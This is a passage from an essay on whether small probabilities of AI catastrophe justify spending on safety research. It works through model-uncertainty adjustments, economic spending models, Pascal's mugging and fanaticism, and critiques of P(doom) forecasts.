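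Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster, X, only on the assumption that the assessment is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The vertical bar means "if". Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. You are 95% confident that the model is right, and if it is wrong you would put the chance at 1%. The case where the model is right contributes 0.000001 × 0.95, or a little under one in a million. The case where it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The total is about 1 in 2,000, which is about 500 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

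The result therefore depends on the two guesses that nobody has modelled. The table keeps the 95% trust and varies the other numbers.

| The model's estimate | Your estimate if the model is wrong | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 170,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 94% |

The adjustment matters most for extreme estimates. It barely changes a 5% estimate, so it makes little difference to people who already give AI catastrophe a chance of a few per cent. It also lowers very high estimates, which weakens the case of anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment works in both directions. Doubt raises the probability in their examples only because they chose cases where the original estimate was tiny.

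Mistakes in serious technical work are common enough for the adjustment to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical research which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out lithium-7's contribution.

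But a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. That case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Cases like this are a reason to hesitate before entering 1% in the formula's "model wrong" column.

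### Does this inflate every imagined danger?

A small chance of error can turn one in a million into 1 in 2,000, but the formula changes a decision only when there is some reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other. Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

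Independent evidence also limits the effect. If two arguments for safety each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. In the earlier example, that would reduce the overall risk from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40,000. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their charge unless current physics was wrong, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

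Ord and colleagues were still not fully satisfied. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and that there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety case. The chance of disaster given such a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, so they asked for more analysis. The collider has since run without disaster, but nearly everyone expected that, so it is little evidence of whether their caution was excessive. The episode does show that this reasoning leads much more readily to a demand for more study than to a case for stopping.

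Chappell (2025) argues more generally in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a person can be 99% confident in a view on which little is at stake and still face high stakes on average, because the other 1% may involve an enormous loss. A single credible high-stakes model is enough to produce this result. Chappell accepts that an equally large stake on the other side could cancel the first, and that some stories deserve too little confidence to count, such as a stranger's promise of an enormous payoff in Pascal's mugging.

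AI clearly differs from the pencil, since researchers have described ways in which it could cause a catastrophe. It is less clear whether other stakes cancel out, because advanced AI might also cure diseases and save many lives. That possibility counts heavily against abandoning AI but hardly counts against safety research, which would leave most of those benefits in place.

### How much to spend

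The economist Charles Jones has turned the remaining question into a formula. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

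Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction that comes from consuming *c*, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. The person should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it would buy:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The dash after u and δ indicates a rate of change. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *c* × u′(*c*), and writing *s* for the share of income spent on safety gives

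s / (1 − s) = [−x × δ′(x) / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV / (c × u′(c))]

In words, safety spending divided by consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life.

Jones starts with deliberately low numbers. He sets effectiveness at 0.01, so a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180, because US agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. (Economists infer such values from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.) The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so safety would deserve a little under 1.8% of income.

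Jones then builds a fuller model. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and the danger comes in ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Half the risk | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
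| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in five years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Changing the baseline either by lowering the risk to 0.1% or by making spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the best amount to zero. The earlier reading of Chappell's premises also produced a risk of 0.1%, which is close to the 0.12% that the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave for the whole period to 2100.

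The larger figures also appear to be inflated by a mismatch of units. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American, using Jones's figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, so the programme costs about four times what it is worth. The model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but measures spending as a share of ten years' income. If both are in the same units, the best amount to spend in the baseline falls to zero, and the average across the simulations must fall too.

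The simpler calculation behind the paper still holds. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's income per person. The case for spending depends most on how much of the risk money can remove, which is an open question. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, and Jones doesn't derive that from any measurement. If safety research is much more effective than that, at least for the first few billion dollars, a large programme could easily be worth its cost.

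In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $3,000. The spending would be worth it if it lowered the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, which is 3% of a 1% risk. Readers who disagree with Jones's model can still use this threshold to test whether the spending is justified.

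### The case without future generations

Some advocates of AI safety argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent trillions of future people from living. Shulman and Thornley think the implications of this argument are too extreme for a democracy to act on. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. It might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not put up with that for long.

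They argue that governments can reach a more moderate conclusion with the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety and pollution. They propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that these would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

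- A catastrophe that size would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

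About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass the test even if we give no weight to future generations. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

This is better evidence for preparing against catastrophes in general than for spending on AI. Most of the money would go towards countering biological threats, and AI safety and governance would get at most about $10 billion. The 0.1-point reduction in risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. On Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points.

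On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion of AI measures would pay for themselves if they lowered the ten-year risk of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 might justify the spending. If that risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 1 in 6,000 per decade, and the measures would have to remove roughly a tenth of it. The sceptics probably expected most of the danger to come later, which would make it harder for the measures to break even. For the reader who put extinction risk at one in ten million, removing all of it would be worth about $1 per American, or some $330 million in total, which would cover some research but not the whole programme.

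### What a small probability does not justify

A 1% chance of catastrophe can justify paying for safety research, even though catastrophe is unlikely. The same chance need not justify ending AI development. Research costs money but leaves most of the benefits of AI intact, while a halt would give up those benefits, so anyone arguing for one has to weigh the risk against everything AI might have provided.

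In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, but with a one-off chance of killing everyone. He asks how large that chance can be before people should refuse the technology. The answer depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. At 2 or 3, satisfaction can't rise above a ceiling, however rich people become.

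| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With infinite consumption at once | With 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In a simpler version of the model, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 1 is about 33%. Jones finds the most extreme results at that level unappealing, and notes that many economists use values above 1. The acceptable risks in the last column are higher because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, a person with a high risk aversion might reasonably accept a one in four chance of disaster. Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in Jones's example if AI also halves the death rate.

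Someone who accepts this model and puts the risk at 1% would go ahead with AI in every case in the table, but could still want to spend heavily on safety. At 20%, the worried group's estimate in the adversarial collaboration, someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would not go ahead unless AI would also halve the death rate.

Other reasonable assumptions give much stricter limits on acceptable risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world without transformative AI with one in which it raises growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone at once. In one of their central cases, the acceptable risk is about 45% with a risk aversion of 1, about 0.28% at 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 at 2. They don't count longer lives as a benefit, and people today are already close to maximum satisfaction in their model, so there is little left to gain. On these assumptions, a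 1% risk could justify refusing the technology. They warn that the people who decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, may be much less averse to risk than everyone else.

Both models probably make the choice starker than it is. Jones leaves out safety spending and notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of the model, looks at pausing, and a correction in August 2025 found that some pauses were worthwhile. Pausing means losing only a few years of AI's benefits, so it can be worthwhile at a level of risk too low to justify giving up AI for good, provided people use the time to make AI safer.

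## The objection that the argument trades on tiny probabilities

The case for spending on safety multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the size of the loss. Critics point out that the same multiplication can justify almost any demand, because whoever makes it can always describe a bigger loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and people who dismiss AI risk often say the argument for taking it seriously is an example.

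### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for numbers too big to write out. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in the tower, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

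Almost nobody would pay. But paying has the higher expected value unless the probability of the threat being real is around one in 3^^^^3 or lower, and a probability that small is hard to justify. One standard way of making Occam's razor precise gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its description is, but the stranger can add another arrow, which makes the threat only one character longer and the number of victims unimaginably larger. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else. He had no satisfactory solution, but would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

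*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician, to hand over his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so he hands it over.

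Giving a lower probability would not have helped Pascal, because the mugger asks for the probability first and then chooses the reward. Pascal is vulnerable because he thinks that a thousand times as many happy days are always a thousand times as good, and that no probability is too small to count.

### The charge against AI safety

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox about a weekend he spent with effective altruists at Google. He kept hearing that even a minute chance of lowering AI risk matters more than fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews objected that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints. He also thought that people were making the probabilities up. A $1,000 donation saves 10^35 lives on average if it lowers the risk by 10^-17,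 but practically none if it lowers the risk by 10^-66. Matthews doubted that anyone could tell which number was closer to the truth.

Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that 10^-66 is not a serious estimate of anything. He imagined a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hitting a researcher who had just won the lottery twice in a row, on the day a newspaper reported a tied presidential election. By his rough arithmetic, this would still be ten times more likely than 10^-66. He added that people who worry about AI mostly agree that arguments from tiny probabilities are shaky, and seldom use them.

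The critics were responding to a real argument, though. Matthews was quoting Bostrom, who had written that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth many times more than a billion lives.

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging of this kind that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague that would kill everyone. The only firm able to make a vaccine in time also brews the pub's beer, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance, and the story about the beer a one in a million chance if the plague is real. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion. But ten quadrillion people might live on Earth over the next billion years, so buying the stranger a pint saves ten lives on average. Even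 if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

Balfour's stranger then explains that every action has some tiny chance of affecting human survival. Driving to one shop instead of another might prevent a collision with a diplomat who is about to stop a nuclear war. Someone who took expected value literally would have to choose shops by their effect on the chance of human survival.

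### "Ten per cent is an ordinary probability"

People who work on AI safety usually reply that their probabilities are not tiny. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports asking them how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, roughly the chance that a random person has red hair. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is small but not infinitesimal, so the argument is not a Pascal's mugging.

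One of Brennan's readers objected that critics who mention Pascal have a different small probability in mind, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. A high risk of extinction makes that future less likely. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on those future people, but not to the calculations by Shulman and Thornley that count only people alive today.

Gregory Lewis, who also works on existential risk, argues that even much smaller probabilities can deserve attention. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still plan for it before every take-off, and passengers are glad that they do. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, and the rate is that low partly because engineers and inspectors take care. Astronomers track asteroids even though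 the chance of one large enough to devastate the planet hitting Earth is between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should invoke Pascal's mugging for probabilities of one in a million or more. He leaves open whether different rules apply to probabilities like 10^-60.

Airlines can count crashes over millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. This lack of data is a reason to distrust estimates of AI risk, but that is a different objection from saying the probabilities are too small to matter.

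### The chance of making a difference

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that the usual reply relies on the wrong probability. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the chance that the stranger can do this is only one in a "bajillion", but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

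Nobody should find that convincing. The value of paying depends on how much it changes the probability of hell:

chance of hell if you refuse − chance of hell if you pay

If the stranger is lying, the probability of disaster is 50% whether or not you pay, so paying makes no difference. Similarly, a high P(doom) doesn't show that any particular person can lower it. But nobody can reduce a 1% risk by more than one percentage point, so a very low P(doom) is a good reason to think that AI safety work achieves little.

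In 2015, Robert Wiblin gave a version of the usual reply that estimates how much one person could contribute. In his example, someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within a century, and thinks there is a 30% chance that more and earlier work would solve the safety problem. Five people working on it for their whole careers might provide 1% of that improvement, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying this by the 10% chance of superintelligence gives 0.03 percentage points for the team and 0.006 for each member, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin said it was reasonable to find these numbers far too optimistic, but that critics should then argue about the numbers. They would certainly be optimistic for someone joining the field today, because Wiblin assumed that five people would increase the total effort by 20%, which implies a field of about 25.

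Thornley also thinks that AI safety passes the test, because the outcome is still undecided and his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since many people are that close to a president and have no effect on policy. An estimate like Wiblin's, which specifies what the work is supposed to achieve, gives critics more to examine.

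The alley also differs from AI safety because the stranger will either help or do nothing, while safety work can make things worse. A technique that makes AI more reliable might also make it easier to sell, which would speed up its development. One of Thornley's readers observed that most people in the field think some respected projects are raising the risk, but disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that people should subtract the chance of causing a catastrophe from the chance of preventing one. If a project has a three in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one, the net benefit is one in a million. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, the size of the stakes is no reason to go ahead.

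### One person's chance or everyone's?

Suppose that 10,000 people working on AI safety together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by one in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, that comes to 8,000 lives saved per worker in expectation, or 200 a year over a 40-year career. The table repeats the calculation with two lower estimates of the risk from earlier in the debate.

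| What 10,000 people achieve | Average effect per person | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the risk by one percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Remove a tenth of the 0.12% risk that sceptics gave in 2023 | About 1 in 83 million | 96 |
| Remove all of a one in ten million risk | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

It may seem odd to speak of one person's share, because humanity either survives or doesn't. But nobody knows how much work survival will take. Imagine a 1% chance that safety work will succeed only if the field reaches some particular size, which is equally likely to be any number up to 10,000. Each person then has a one in a million chance of being the one who makes the difference. Voting works in a similar way. (The average can still mislead someone deciding whether to join. If the first few thousand researchers take the most promising projects, the next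 one will probably add less.)

Anyone who maximises expected value reaches the same conclusion from the group's figure or the individual's, because 10,000 shares of 8,000 lives add up to 80 million. The choice matters only to people who ignore small probabilities. If each of the 10,000 decides that one in a million is too small to act on, none of them helps, and the risk remains a percentage point higher than it needed to be. Lewis gives the more familiar example of crossing a road without looking, which carries perhaps an 8 in a million chance of injury each time. Someone who dismissed that risk and crossed this way every day for 50 years would have a roughly one in seven chance of injury.

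This reasoning doesn't justify paying the mugger. If a million people handed over their wallets, the total chance of a payoff would still be tiny, because every payment depends on the same incredible claim about magic. So it makes sense to ask if many similar actions would together have a sizeable effect. For AI safety, the answer depends on whether the field as a whole can do much good.

A government can ask that question directly, since it decides on whole programmes. In the discussion of Thornley's essay, one participant said that people who cite a high P(doom) are often arguing about what society should do, and assume that society could reduce the risk substantially. Thornley agreed that this assumption was safe enough for governments, but not for individuals. Shulman and Thornley's proposed measures, for example, were meant to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which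 is far larger than a Pascalian probability.

A funder is somewhere in between. On the figures in the first row, a grant that pays for 100 of the 10,000 careers lowers the risk by about one in 10,000, if those people would not otherwise have done the work. It would be strange for the funder to approve the whole programme but reject every salary in it because each one has too small an effect.

Someone choosing a career has to use the individual figure and compare it with what else they could do. A seat belt is worth wearing against a very small risk because it takes almost no effort, while a career takes most of what a person can contribute. A cancer researcher might also have only a small chance of a breakthrough, but can at least see the field make progress every year. A person could reasonably choose cancer research for that reason without thinking that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging.

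### Should very small probabilities count at all?

Philosophers use *fanaticism* for the view that even the tiniest chance of a large enough prize is better than a certain good. The view is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. That seems a good trade. The next ticket is worth 100 years and is again only 0.1% less likely to work. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

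Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Reckless theories imply that all the trades are worth making. Timid theories imply that, at some point, no prize is big enough to make up for a tiny extra risk. The remaining theories imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton chooses a form of timidity, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This rule would let Pascal keep his wallet, but Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of it either leads back to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences. Another option is to say that value has an upper limit, so that at some point the mugger cannot offer anything better.

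Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on remote events that they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, explains a closely related argument, which is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose you can create one happy life for certain or take a 2% chance of creating 99. Far away is a planet that you can't influence. There is a 2% chance that it contains no happy lives, and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. Your gamble pays off exactly when the planet contains none. These are the combined totals:

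| Happy lives in total | Chance if you play safe | Chance if you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

Gambling only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best, so it is clearly better. If the distant planet should make no difference to your decision, you should also gamble when you leave it out. The same reasoning applies if you replace 98 with a trillion, which lowers the chance of success to about two in a trillion.

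Even so, Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive. A more general version of the rule about distant places contradicts the rule that the option with the better spread of outcomes is the better choice, and the argument needs both. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, try to show why Pascal can refuse the mugger without ignoring small probabilities in general. For all Pascal knows, some other being is just as likely to reward him for *keeping* the wallet. The two possibilities cancel out, much as they did for the dropped pencil. Pascal overlooks the second only because the mugger has drawn attention to the first. The possibilities don't cancel out when someone drives a car, because the emissions are more likely to do harm than good, so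 even a very small expected harm counts. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of Balfour's far-fetched risks do cancel out.

Little of this affects the case for AI safety if that case rests on people alive today. An upper limit on value would make no difference unless it were so low that losing 8 billion lives was hardly worse than losing a few million. A rule like Monton's would matter to an individual if the cut-off were above one in a million, but a cut-off that high would also imply that pilots could skip much of their training. Under Hiller and Hasan's approach, the case depends on whether safety work is more likely to help than to harm, which supporters of that work have to show anyway.

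The debate matters much more to people whose argument relies on the vast number of lives that might exist in the future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend that kind of longtermism, wrote in 2021 that one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail was if a non-fanatical theory were correct. If the risk is one in ten million, as in the last row of the first table, 10,000 careers would save about 800 lives on average even if they removed it completely, and most of those people could probably do more good elsewhere. The work would look like the best use of their lives only if trillions of future people were also counted, and the comparison with Pascal's mugger would then be fair.

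## The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

A 10% chance of extinction is far too large to be Pascalian, but that matters only if there is some reason to believe the estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think there isn't. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They don't object to academics making the estimates or companies using them.

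They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI, and they know of only three ways to provide it.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Most risk estimates come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of crashing from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Someone forecasting whether a country will leave the eurozone can look at failed negotiations, or at other countries that have left international agreements. People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and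 deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier, and the estimates don't address whether people could control AGI.

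That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

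Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good track record, a common reason to trust a forecaster, can't justify trusting estimates of AI risk. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. The second forecaster could therefore keep giving one-in-a-million events a 1% chance with little effect on her score.

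This is too pessimistic, because only 1% of the questions in the example are about rare events, and a test designed to expose the second forecaster's errors would ask only about those. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none happens, she is almost certainly overestimating, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about once in 23,000 tries. But the tournament had only 38 near-term questions, too few for such a test. And someone who is good at judging the risk of rare floods may be bad at judging the risk from AI, so the lack of a reference class is still a problem.

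### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that stating a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community.

They also blame the scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives something a 0% chance gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so it is safer to aim high. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% would do best to report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. But that report isn't biased, because about 0.5% is the overall probability if both figures are equally believable. Doubt about a model can raise a very low estimate for the same reason.

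In a long series of blog posts, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the arguments for existential risk from climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, and concluded that the published estimates were far higher than the evidence supported. On AI he concentrated on Carlsmith's report, which he thought offered too little argument for the claim that misaligned systems would seek power over humans. This criticism is more useful than a general suspicion of forecasters, because it identifies the premise that Carlsmith's defenders need to support better. If that premise were one-tenth as likely as Carlsmith thought, the overall estimate would fall from about 5% to 0.5%. But, as Chappell argues, a high-risk model still counts towards the average if it is even somewhat credible.

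### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor think a government, unlike a gambler, has to give reasons for acting on a probability, because a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister who acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it first. Their main example is a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Companies and researchers who rely on such models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger, and telling them that some experts put its probability at 10% would be a poor explanation.

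This is a strong argument against justifying a ban with a probability estimate alone. It is much weaker against funding safety research, which restricts almost nobody's freedom. It also leaves out the people exposed to the danger, who might reasonably reject a company's belief that its next model is safe and who haven't been asked for their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, but someone who starts from the right not to be endangered would put it on the company.

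Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people communicate much by quoting these numbers. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook as optimistic because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking estimates, and that officials take only vague fears from those estimates.

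### The case for stating numbers anyway

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that people can't avoid judging probabilities, and that leaving out the numbers only makes those judgements harder to examine. Phrases like "very unlikely" mean different things to different people. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a forecast, and readers might want to know how large an increase Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

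The reply gives the example of two people who disagree about AI. One puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the other at 10%. They consider how their estimates would change if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance, and would raise the estimate of extinction to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance, and would move only to 10.2%. They have found a disagreement that events could settle.

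The first person's estimates are also inconsistent, which nobody would have noticed if this person had said "very unlikely" each time instead of giving numbers. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction if it happens, is one in 100,000. That is already ten times the first person's overall estimate.

Stated forecasts can also be updated in public. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. This rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success doesn't show that the forecasters were well calibrated. They also found out within three months whether they were right, while people forecasting extinction by 2100 get no such feedback.

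The numbers are useful for finding disagreements and inconsistencies, but they don't have the authority people sometimes give them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey average can't justify an expensive policy by itself, since a thousand people can share the same unfounded guess. But an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. As one of their readers pointed out, someone who thinks the risk is unknowable can't also be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

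The two sides disagree less about forecasting nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting how AI will affect jobs or military spending, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. The Metaculus employee thinks much of the value of forecasting existential risk comes from identifying warning signs.

Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. The meaning of "the risk if we do nothing" is clear for asteroids and reasonably clear for climate change. But AI companies have to make their products do what customers want, so some work on control happens anyway, and nobody can say what level of risk corresponds to doing nothing. This makes a single P(doom) a poor guide to policy. The problem matters less when comparing two specific policies, because we only need to know which would leave the world safer and with what drawbacks.

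### Choosing without an agreed probability

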